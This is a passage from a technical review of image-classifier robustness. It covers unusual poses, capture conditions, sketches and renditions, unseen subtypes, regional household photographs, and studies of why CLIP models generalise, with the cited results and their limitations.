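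The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of rotation because the random positions also moved the objects sideways and far from the camera, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close. There is stronger evidence from poses that the network had classified correctly, where a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause a mistake. Beyond rendered images, Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of objects in unusual poses, such as flipped over, that the network also got wrong.

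Almost all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other ImageNet networks (99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50). If those networks also fail on about 97% of random poses, most of this overlap is expected and is only weak evidence of a shared weakness. The 75.5% that also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative.

Later networks were far better at recognizing rotated objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) rendered each object in 180 random orientations on a grey background. The best of its 37 networks, an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of the random poses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 97% from 2018, because the main rotation test did not also shrink the objects or move them around the frame.

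ImageNet-V and its successor, ImageNet-V+, contain only images from hard viewpoints, which an attack finds by searching for ranges of camera positions from which a classifier fails. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes ImageNet-V+, which has nearly 100,000 images, about ten times as many as ImageNet-V. A low score shows that bad viewpoints exist, but not how often they would occur in use. The norm-bounded test has the same limitation, but its attacker changes pixels instead of moving the camera.

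### People and unusual poses

A strange pose can make an object hard for anyone to recognise. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people struggle too, using the same 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects for 24 people and 12 models. They chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

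The people saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured noise that interrupts further processing in the brain. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
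| Average of five vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds and recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The five vision networks lost more than 30 points of accuracy on the rotated objects. Neither network design nor training set size made much difference, even though one network was trained on 3.6 billion images.

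The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks because Ollikka and colleagues had used an EfficientNet to select the poses, and about half of the rotated pictures were ones it had got wrong. The five vision networks, which did not include that EfficientNet, averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rest. People were right on nearly all the pictures in both groups, so they did outperform the networks, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the table.

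At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the networks, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. For example, two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

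The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, while people saw that the overall shape was wrong for one. But the networks picked up a jellyfish's fine markings, while people who had only a glimpse could mistake it for a lampshade. The researchers interpreted these few examples by eye, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Extra viewing time may help people because the brain collects more evidence, or because later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. The five vision networks process each picture in a single forward pass, so more time doesn't help them. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that adding feedback to networks might help, but their experiment doesn't test this. Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on this two-choice test in 2024, so the test was already too easy to separate the best models from people.

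### Lighting, weather and cameras

There is less evidence about lighting. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects under bright, medium and dark lighting, and for the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 points between settings. They conclude that poses which cause errors do so under all three settings. This is weak evidence about how lighting affects ordinary views, because accuracy was already too close to zero to fall much.

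OOD-CV, the collection of real photographs that Dünkel and colleagues compared with their generated snow images, sorts pictures by whether the pose, shape, texture, context or weather is unusual. The pictures also differ in other ways, such as size and quality, so the dataset cannot cleanly show which change causes a failure.

Rephotographing the same picture avoids this problem by keeping the scene fixed. ImageNet-ES contains ImageNet pictures rephotographed from a screen under 54 combinations of light and camera settings, and ES Diverse contains printed pictures rephotographed under 162 combinations. Both start from the same 1,000 pictures, five from each of 200 classes.

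Capture conditions alone can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. Wei and colleagues sorted these conditions by the average accuracy of their 44 classifiers, calling them mild if it was at least 40%, severe if it was between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it was below 20%. Some of the pictures taken in extreme conditions may be hard for people as well.

Under the most extreme print conditions, simulated corruptions no longer predict which pictures a classifier will get wrong, possibly because each one applies a single fault to a finished photograph, whereas a camera in poor light can add noise, shift the colours and lose detail in dark areas at once.

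Of the changes covered here, recent classifiers are least accurate on the extreme recaptures. Turning an object far from its usual position comes next, with losses of about 14 points for SigLIP and 15 for GPT-4o in Ollikka and colleagues' test. The more moderate variety in ObjectNet now lowers the best models' accuracy much less. This ranking is rough because the tests use different models and numbers of labels, and the rotation results date from 2024.

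### Training on more views

If classifiers fail because their training pictures rarely show an object from behind or below, training on more views should help. In the first attempt, Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the ImageNet training pictures, but the resulting network did not generalise well to other objects of the same classes. With only one 3D model per class, it may have learned how one particular school bus looks upside down rather than school buses in general.

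Rotating ordinary photographs during training takes fewer resources, but it helps only with the same kind of rotation, because a rotated photograph of a chair's front contains no information about its underside. According to Ollikka and colleagues' account of the 2022 study, networks trained this way do well on pictures turned like a steering wheel but still do poorly when the object turns in depth.

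Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, had more success with an approach borrowed from training against norm-bounded attacks. In simplified form, for an object with label y, training looks for weights w that solve

min_w max_p E[loss(f_w(x_v), y)], with the viewpoint v drawn from p.

Here x_v is the picture of the object from viewpoint v, f_w is the classifier with weights w, and p is a probability distribution over viewpoints. The inner step searches for a distribution that maximizes the classifier's average loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, so it can cover several separate regions of high loss at once, such as views from directly above and directly behind.

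This training significantly improved robustness to viewpoint in several kinds of classifier. The 3D collection built for this work has about 1,000 objects, ten for each of 100 classes, which may partly explain why the training succeeded where the 2018 attempt failed.

Training on real photographs from unusual angles also helps, though less than one might expect. In a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. However, retraining only the last layer leaves the network's internal features unchanged, so it can do little if those features don't capture what a chair looks like from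 below.

Models trained on web-scale data still benefit from more varied training images. Bolya and colleagues added heavy cropping, brightness and colour changes, and mirroring to training on 2.3 billion captioned images. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points, while the average over six tests, including ObjectNet, rose by only 0.7 points.

Training on videos raised the ObjectNet accuracy of Bolya and colleagues' largest model from 87.1% to 88.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 85.2% to 85.4%. Videos often show the same object from several sides and under changing light, which *TuringViT* gives as a reason to train on them. These extra views may explain the larger gain on ObjectNet, but Bolya and colleagues did not compare the videos with an equal number of additional still images, so the gain may have another cause.

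## What happens when the object itself looks different?

Classifiers trained on photographs lose much of their accuracy when an object is drawn or sculpted, belongs to a variety missing from the training data, or comes from a household unlike those in most web photographs. Models trained on web-scale data have recovered much of the loss on drawings. Accuracy gaps between world regions have not closed in the same way, although doubtful labels may explain some of them.

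### Drawings, paintings and toys

People recognise line drawings about as quickly and accurately as photographs, according to 1988 research cited in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, tests whether classifiers can do the same. Its pictures came mainly from Flickr. Paid online workers filtered them, and graduate students then checked them.

DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave the best result at release, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 46.8%. Training the network first on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised accuracy only to 37.2%. A deeper network, ResNet-152, reached 41.3%, and a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks reached 41.5%.

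*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes but only one style. The researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and kept only black-and-white results. They deleted irrelevant pictures by hand, aiming for 50 per class, and filled any shortfall with flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet's accuracy was 12.0% on the sketches, compared with about 56% on ImageNet photographs.

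Wang and colleagues suspected that AlexNet relied too much on small details. For example, it had labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of the fur. They retrained it with a penalty on features that predict the class from a small patch alone. Accuracy on sketches rose by only one point, to 13.1%, so either the penalty didn't remove this reliance or the reliance explains little of the failure.

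Web-scale models do far better on both tests. A large 2021 version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to figures collected in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023). The best models of 2025 probably score higher, since they reach 88% on ObjectNet's shared classes, where this version of CLIP scored 72%. How much of the improvement is robustness depends on whether the training data already contained such drawings.

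In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a medium-sized CLIP model, still a common starting point for research. It scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. They also tried more than 20 methods that adjust the model or its answers during testing, without any labels. The best scores were 79.3% on ImageNet-R and 52.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, from two different methods. The unadjusted model averaged only 25.5% on ImageNet-C, so its corruption score alone would have suggested much lower accuracy on sketches.

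The two rendition tests are not independent, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Their scores are also not directly comparable, because ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes. This probably accounts for some of the 28-point difference between each CLIP model's two scores.

### How much of the loss comes from the change of style?

A sketch may be harder to classify than a photograph even for a network that has trained on sketches. Researchers can use DomainNet to separate this difficulty from the effect of changing style, because it has training pictures in every style. It contains about 600,000 pictures of 345 classes in six styles. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected five of the styles for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* by typing each class name and style into image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours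 filtering the 1.2 million results and kept the 423,500 pictures that two of them agreed on. The sixth style consists of doodles from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-101 networks, in per cent.

| Test pictures | Trained on photographs | Trained on the same style as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Paintings | 49.4 | 66.3 |
| Clip art | 48.4 | 69.3 |
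| Sketches | 38.8 | 60.7 |
| Infographics | 22.2 | 34.5 |
| Doodles | 6.4 | 66.8 |

The network trained on photographs loses 41 points of accuracy when tested on sketches. Training on sketches recovers 22 of them. The other 19 may be lost because sketches are harder to classify or because the training set is smaller, since DomainNet has about 200 sketches per class and 500 photographs. A network trained on doodles classifies them nearly as well as networks trained on paintings or clip art classify those styles, so the change of style causes almost all of the photograph-trained network's failure on doodles, where its accuracy is 6.4%. Infographics are hard even for a network trained on them.

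These networks date from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The comparison is still useful because people often treat a low score on an unusual style as a measure of the shift alone.

### Varieties missing from training

A classifier that has learned "dog" from some breeds should recognise others. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests this by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then randomly dividing the original classes within each group between training and testing. In LIVING-17, for example, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so differences in how they were collected have little effect on the results.

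The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, on all four tasks. The number in each task's name is how many broad classes it has. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained the network's final layer on pictures of the new subtypes.

| Task | Training subtypes per class | Familiar subtypes | New subtypes | New subtypes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
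| NON-LIVING-26 | 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |
| ENTITY-13 | 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| ENTITY-30 | 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |

On LIVING-17, accuracy drops by 34 points, and retraining recovers 28 (about 80%). The recovered share is lowest on ENTITY-13, at 58%. The network's internal features therefore distinguish the new subtypes fairly well, and much of the failure comes from how the final layer uses them. The recovery figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose one of the retraining settings by its accuracy on the test pictures. Retraining also needs labelled pictures of the new subtypes, which a developer may not have.

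The test is manageable for people. Annotators saw example pictures from two unnamed classes and sorted new pictures between them. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on unfamiliar subtypes. On the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subtypes but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Methods aimed at the standard tests helped little or not at all. Training against L2 attacks changed accuracy on new subtypes by between −4.3 and +0.8 points, depending on the task, the network and the size of the attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the new subtypes in LIVING-17 from 58.2% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on familiar subtypes also fell, from 92.0% to 80.1%, so some of that drop reflects a weaker network overall. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune the amount of noise, and less noise might do less harm.

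Training on repainted pictures improved robustness on ImageNet-R but reduced it here, leaving the same ResNet-18 at 44.0% on new subtypes. Texture probably helps a model recognise an unfamiliar snake or bear, whose scales or fur resemble those of its relatives, but it doesn't help with a line drawing.

### Household objects around the world

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects and activities in people's homes, taken by professionals and volunteers. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, count 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, sorted into 291 topics such as "toothbrush" and "bed". Each picture comes with the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 45 pictures from Canada and 4,704 from India.

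GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a more balanced dataset of 61,940 photographs showing 40 kinds of object. More than 4,500 paid contributors in six world regions took the photographs, at a cost of $1.08 each. The instructions asked for a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the frame, with nothing in front of it. These rules reduce differences in viewing conditions, so the results depend more on the objects themselves, although the surroundings still vary.

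A small CLIP model correctly classified 85.8% of GeoDE's European pictures and 78.7% of its African ones. Accuracy varied much more for some objects. It was 95% for stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and 88% for fences in Europe and about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether chance could explain such differences by repeatedly dividing each object's pictures into six random groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. This was still true for 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allowed for testing 40 objects.

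### Does progress on ImageNet narrow the regional gap?

To find out, Richards and colleagues tested 98 models, from early ImageNet networks to CLIP. They defined the geographic disparity as

Δ = max |P_i − P_j|,

where P_i is a model's accuracy in region i. In practice, this was mostly the gap between Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst.

Across the models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with about 1.5 extra points on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, but only 0.5 on Dollar Street. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast on Dollar Street's European pictures as on its African ones, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model, which suggests that much of the tripling comes from the very weakest models.

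A widening gap in percentage points is also partly due to arithmetic. Suppose a weak model is right on 16% of pictures in Europe and 10% in Africa, and a better one on 30% and 20%. The gap has grown from 6 points to 10, but the odds of a correct answer have risen by the same factor, 2.25, in both places. Richards and colleagues' result therefore does not show that newer models are more skewed against African households than older ones were. Still, accuracy itself matters to people who have to use the model in Africa, and it has improved more slowly there.

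On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, so the gap did not widen as it did on Dollar Street. A model's ImageNet accuracy also did not predict its gap. The best CLIP model had a gap of 6.5 points, and ResNets averaged 5.0. Progress on ImageNet has not narrowed the gap on either dataset.

*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a method for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, reports a similar pattern in a test on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models that the method rated highest improved accuracy for all income groups, but by more points for richer households.

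Richards and colleagues found that larger models and training sets did not narrow the gap, and that methods designed for robustness had mixed effects. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's gap on Dollar Street from 15.2 to 13.5 points but raised it on GeoDE from 5.0 to 5.2. AugMix alone reduced both gaps by one to two points.

Training on suitable pictures worked much better. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on part of Dollar Street. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap shrank from 17.1 points to 5.5. Some of this gain must come from learning how Dollar Street names things, but not all of it, because the network also improved on GeoDE, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

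### Changes over the years

Objects also change in appearance over time, as shops are refitted and products redesigned. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on shopfront pictures from 2019. Its error was 27.2% on test pictures from the same year, 28.3% on those from 2018 and 27.7% on those from 2017. With 10,000 pictures in each test set, differences this small could be chance.

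One or two years is a short time for a shopfront, and the test pictures were older than the training pictures, whereas a classifier in use meets newer ones. The result is reassuring about short gaps between training and use, but we cannot infer from it how well a classifier would perform after ten or twenty years of new designs.

### When the label itself is in doubt

All these tests assume that changing an object's appearance doesn't change its correct label. ImageNet-R, for example, counts both a tattoo of a dog and a plush toy dog as dogs. DomainNet requires two annotators to agree, which removes many doubtful drawings. This makes the labels more reliable and probably makes the test easier. ImageNet-Sketch still contained errors after it was cleaned by hand. ImageNet-R reused its drawings but left out the "pirate ship" class because the pictures in it were wrong.

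BREEDS has a different problem, because its broad classes come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand to group things that look alike, but ENTITY-30 still counts a knee pad and a maillot, which is a swimsuit, as footwear. A network that learned "footwear" from clogs and running shoes has little basis for putting a knee pad in that class, so part of the measured drop is not a failure of robustness.

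The hardest cases are different household objects that serve the same purpose. Dollar Street puts a clay pot used to keep food cool under "refrigerator" and a straw mat under "bed". Its "stove/hob" topic includes a picture from Togo where the relevant object is charcoal. A classifier that answers "charcoal" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. GeoDE's definition of a stove leaves out charcoal and wood. After too few stove pictures came in, contributors were told that the word covered any electric, gas or induction cooking surface.

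Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Richards and colleagues consider the labels in both datasets high quality because the households that took the photographs also labelled them. Nwatu and colleagues used AI models to name the object in each Dollar Street picture, then asked GPT-4o whether it matched the topic. On average, 38% of the pictures in a topic did not match. This figure may be too high, since the models could have misidentified objects or rejected near-synonyms, but even half that rate would matter.

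Labels may also help explain why Dollar Street remains so much harder than GeoDE. In one comparison in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the two larger models misclassified 47% to 50% of Dollar Street's pictures but only 5% to 6% of GeoDE's. GeoDE's fewer classes and clearer photographs may also contribute to the gap.

Nwatu and colleagues replaced each topic's name with a description of what the object is for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This shrank the difference in CLIP's performance between high- and low-income households by a median of 6 percentage points. The model had not changed, so that part of the difference came from the wording of the labels.

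## Has training on web-scale data solved the problem?

Training on web-scale data has raised accuracy on several semantic shifts by a wide margin, but it hasn't solved the problem. Most of the improvement on drawings comes from having drawings in the training set, so it is weak evidence that these models could handle styles absent from their training data. Web-scale models still make more mistakes when an animal appears in an unusual place. It is less clear how much of the gain on photographs from odd angles comes from similar training pictures.

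### What changed with CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text. Training pulls each picture's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions, which is called a contrastive loss. To classify a picture x, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP computes

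P(y | x) = exp(s(x, t_y) / γ) / Σ_k exp(s(x, t_k) / γ),

where t_y is the text for class y, s is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and γ is a constant learned in training. CLIP can therefore take the ImageNet test without any training on ImageNet.

Before CLIP, training on more data was the only method that had made much progress on shifts between collections of photographs, and Taori and colleagues found that it did not always help. CLIP did much better. Most ImageNet classifiers are about 12 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but CLIP models lose only about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

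CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers is larger on drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists a small CLIP model's accuracy as 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary classifier with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches.

### Pictures or captions?

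CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording of the class prompts, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness (accuracy beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts) about the same.

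To separate the effect of captions from that of pictures, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on these captions in the style of CLIP and another on the usual labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of network fell near the same line relating shifted accuracy to standard accuracy, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

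The next experiment kept the images varied but removed most of the language. A network learned from 15 million Flickr images without their captions, by matching altered copies of the same image. It then trained on class labels for the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were higher on this measure than networks trained on ImageNet.

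The last two candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Changing the wording of the class texts affected effective robustness no more than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would, and contrastive training on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the kind of images CLIP was trained on. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

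These controlled models were much weaker than the best CLIP models, so the conclusion depends on the same trends holding at higher accuracy. It is also unclear why the pictures help. Their variety might teach a model something general, or the web might contain pictures like those in the tests.

### Are the test pictures still new?

The web contains many drawings, which ImageNet's annotators left out. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a near-identical match in LAION and 35% of those without a similar one.

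This doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, since popular subjects may be both easier and more often copied. The researchers therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, and deleted every LAION picture x that was more similar still:

s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), taken over all ImageNet training pictures x′.

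Here s measures the similarity of two images using the features of an existing CLIP model. After the deletions, LAION was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. All four training sets also include ImageNet's training images.

| Pictures deleted from LAION | Number (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
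| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by about five points but remained about 30 points above the level expected of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy on ObjectNet didn't fall. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

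But the deletions left millions of other drawings in place. For a test sketch of a dog, they removed the closest sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, so the model could still learn what sketches look like. In a second study from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) filtered pictures by style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the pictures accepted as photographs were photographs.

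By this strict count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, and at least 6.4% even after the earlier study's deletions. The researchers then trained small CLIP models on sets of about 57 million images each. They also used their classifiers to clean the test sets, since some collections of renditions contained photographs and vice versa. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned sets.

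| Training pictures | Test photographs | Test renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures that the filter would reject. Replacing under a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The model trained only on photographs learned something that carried over to drawings, but its effective robustness on them was much lower than that of the usual CLIP models.

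The two studies are consistent. CLIP can learn to recognize a sketch of one thing from sketches of other things, so removing the closest matches from its training data does little harm. It does much worse when it has to recognize sketches after learning only from photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, and the researchers expect it to persist in larger sets, although they didn't train on billions of images.

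Training on sketches is a good solution for someone who needs to classify sketches. But a high score on ImageNet-R does not reliably predict accuracy on a style that is rare on the web.

The source of the gains on ObjectNet is less clear. The model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness on photographic test sets as other LAION models, so drawings in the training data do not explain the gains. LAION may contain many chairs seen from behind, but testing this would require filtering by viewpoint, and the researchers filtered only by style.

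### Which accuracy counts as original?

Researchers usually calculated CLIP's effective robustness using ImageNet accuracy as the original accuracy, even though CLIP had not trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this choice can change which models look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on the 15 million Flickr pictures. On ImageNetV2, the Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from the Flickr pictures.

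Their solution is to use both references at once. Let x be a model's accuracy on a test set that matches one training set, and y its accuracy on a test set that matches the other. Writing logit(a) for ln(a / (1 − a)), the expected shifted accuracy β(x, y) satisfies

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b.

Fitting the weights w_x and w_y and the constant b to many models gives a plane instead of the original method's line. The revised effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus β(x, y). The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images or subsets of them.

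| Shifted test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. The fit included these 14 models, which pulls their average effective robustness towards zero, but models outside the fit gave a similar result. The average for CLIP models that other developers had trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

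Despite this result, a CLIP model trained on LAION recognises many more sketches than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane shows that its accuracy on LAION pictures already predicts this advantage. Since LAION contains many drawings, that accuracy probably measures part of the same skill, and subtracting it removes some of what a user might care about.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

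Another way to find out how models handle the unfamiliar is to invent pictures that hardly exist online. Li and colleagues designed six distortions for LAION-C, each at five strengths:

- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- a glitch effect with shifted strips and colours
- bent vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other pictures
- a checkerboard of bright and dark squares

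Like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, these are not semantic shifts, so a good score says little about cows on beaches.

Li and colleagues checked whether the distortions were unfamiliar using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features across two collections of pictures. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This suggests that the distortions were unfamiliar but doesn't prove it, because an average distance can't rule out a few similar training pictures, and the features came from a CLIP model.

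A very strong distortion might also destroy the information needed to recognise the object, so Li and colleagues trained a large CLIP-based model on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
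| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The distorted pictures evidently still contain enough information for a model to classify most of them, but a model trained this way may use cues that a person would not.

The main comparison covered 58 models and 19 people, who sorted pictures into 16 broad classes over 11,400 trials. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. It was about as accurate on the other three distortions, except on the strongest vertical lines, where people were better. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people in each condition favours the models somewhat, but chance is unlikely to produce such large differences.

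People and models also made different mistakes. Their error consistency, where 0 means no more agreement than chance, ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels. If so, a model could beat people at recognizing objects despite stickers but fail when the background changes.

Models can still do poorly on corruptions, such as blur, that appear in their training data. The models in this study averaged close to 60% or better on ImageNet-C, but many of them had further training on ImageNet. The medium-sized CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested had no such training, and it scored 66.7% on ImageNet but 25.5% on ImageNet-C. The best method for adjusting it during testing raised its ImageNet-C score only to 30.9%.

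### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

ImageNet-R and ObjectNet were made to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test of CLIP's own weaknesses, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 ImageNet animals from the wildlife website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept an animal if one small CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between its best and worst backgrounds for that animal. CounterAnimal has 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds, which are mostly common ones for the animal, and 5,926 with hard backgrounds. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

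The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models tested.

| Model | Easy background | Hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP used to choose the photographs | 67.1 | 37.0 |
| Small CLIP from OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Large CLIP from OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| Large CLIP trained on strictly filtered web data | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |

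The first row overstates the effect, because the same model was used to choose the photographs. But every other CLIP model also lost accuracy, so these photographs are hard for CLIP in general. Larger models and better-filtered training data reduced the drop in accuracy, but more data alone did not reliably do so.

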